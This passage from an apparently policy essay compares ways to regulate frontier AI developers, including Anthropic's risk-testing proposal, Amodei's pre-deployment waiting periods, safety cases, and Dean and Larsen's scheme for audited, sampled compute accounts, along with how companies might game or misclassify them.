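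Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes this approach. It proposes that developers of the most powerful models test them for catastrophic risks, publish the results, hire at least one qualified outside evaluator and protect their models from theft. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The proposal uses spending only to decide who has to comply. A developer would be covered if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

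Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reports that he wants developers to assess the risks before they train a new leading model or use it inside the company, because some dangers arise before a model reaches customers. He also proposes blocking models that cross a capability threshold unless safety and security have improved to match. A developer facing such a block would have a strong reason to spend whatever it took to pass, whether 5% of its budget or 50%. If no amount of money were enough, the developer would have to wait.

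Safety cases fit this approach well, because the developer can support its argument with tests, physical barriers or limits on what the system may do. But it is hard to decide when the argument is good enough. Alignment has no accepted test, so a strict regulator might block every new model, and a lenient one might approve a long report that proves very little.

Developers can also game reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a reluctant company would find hard to get around. He complains that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. A company that would relabel its spending to meet a quota would probably also choose tests that make its risk report look favorable.

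Outside evaluators should help if they are independent and have enough access. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports concern that some evaluators have close ties to the AI industry and share its funders. Developers also run thousands of partly autonomous agents at once, which makes it very hard to review the agents' work as it happens. These problems are serious, but evaluators are at least debating whether a model is dangerous. Under a spending rule, they would be debating which budget an experiment belonged to.

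A standard can still lead to arguments over what counts as safety work, as Amodei's proposed waiting period shows. He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for research on its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. According to Mathur, work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the model has been cleared for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. A team that wants to use the new model during the waiting period has a strong incentive to describe its project as alignment.

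### Audited compute accounts

Governments could also require developers to publish how they use their compute without requiring any particular split. Dean and Larsen have worked out how governments might do this.

A developer would begin by logging every job on its chips. The log would identify the person, AI agent or other software that started each job, and record which chips the job used, for how long, and whether it was research, work for customers, internal use of a model or monitoring. For research, it would include the code and the data. The log would also list any other jobs that a job started, because an AI agent given one harmless-looking task can launch many experiments.

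The developer would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Otherwise, a safety team with a thousand hours on old chips would seem to have as much compute as a training team with a thousand hours on new ones. People and AI systems would sort the research into capability and non-capability work, and the developer would estimate how much of its compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, which would stop a company from reporting only a flattering week.

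Dean and Larsen count dual-use research as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, however much it also helps safety. A project that is 90% safety and 10% capability would presumably count as safety under the rule behind Anthropic's 6%, but it would be capability work under Dean and Larsen's rule unless its effect on capabilities was minimal.

That rule suits its purpose, which is to check whether a developer has really slowed its capability research. A developer couldn't count a training run as non-capability work just because the new model is also more polite. The rule would be a poor basis for a safety minimum, though, because a developer would get no credit for useful work such as training on human feedback. It might even lead developers to move good researchers to less useful projects that count. The non-capability category doesn't measure safety research either,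 since a project can contribute nothing to capabilities or safety.

The developer would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use, so that readers could judge for themselves. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

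An outside auditor would verify the accounts. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish them, first in the safety frameworks California already requires and later in financial disclosures or under a law with real penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully, for fear of signing something false.

The main weakness is misclassification, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put developers under great pressure to make capability work look like something else. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the method could distinguish a developer that uses 20% of its compute for capability research from one that uses 64%, but it isn't accurate enough to enforce a minimum for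 safety research. In their example of a developer that hasn't slowed down, all non-capability research comes to 4%, which is less than the possible error.
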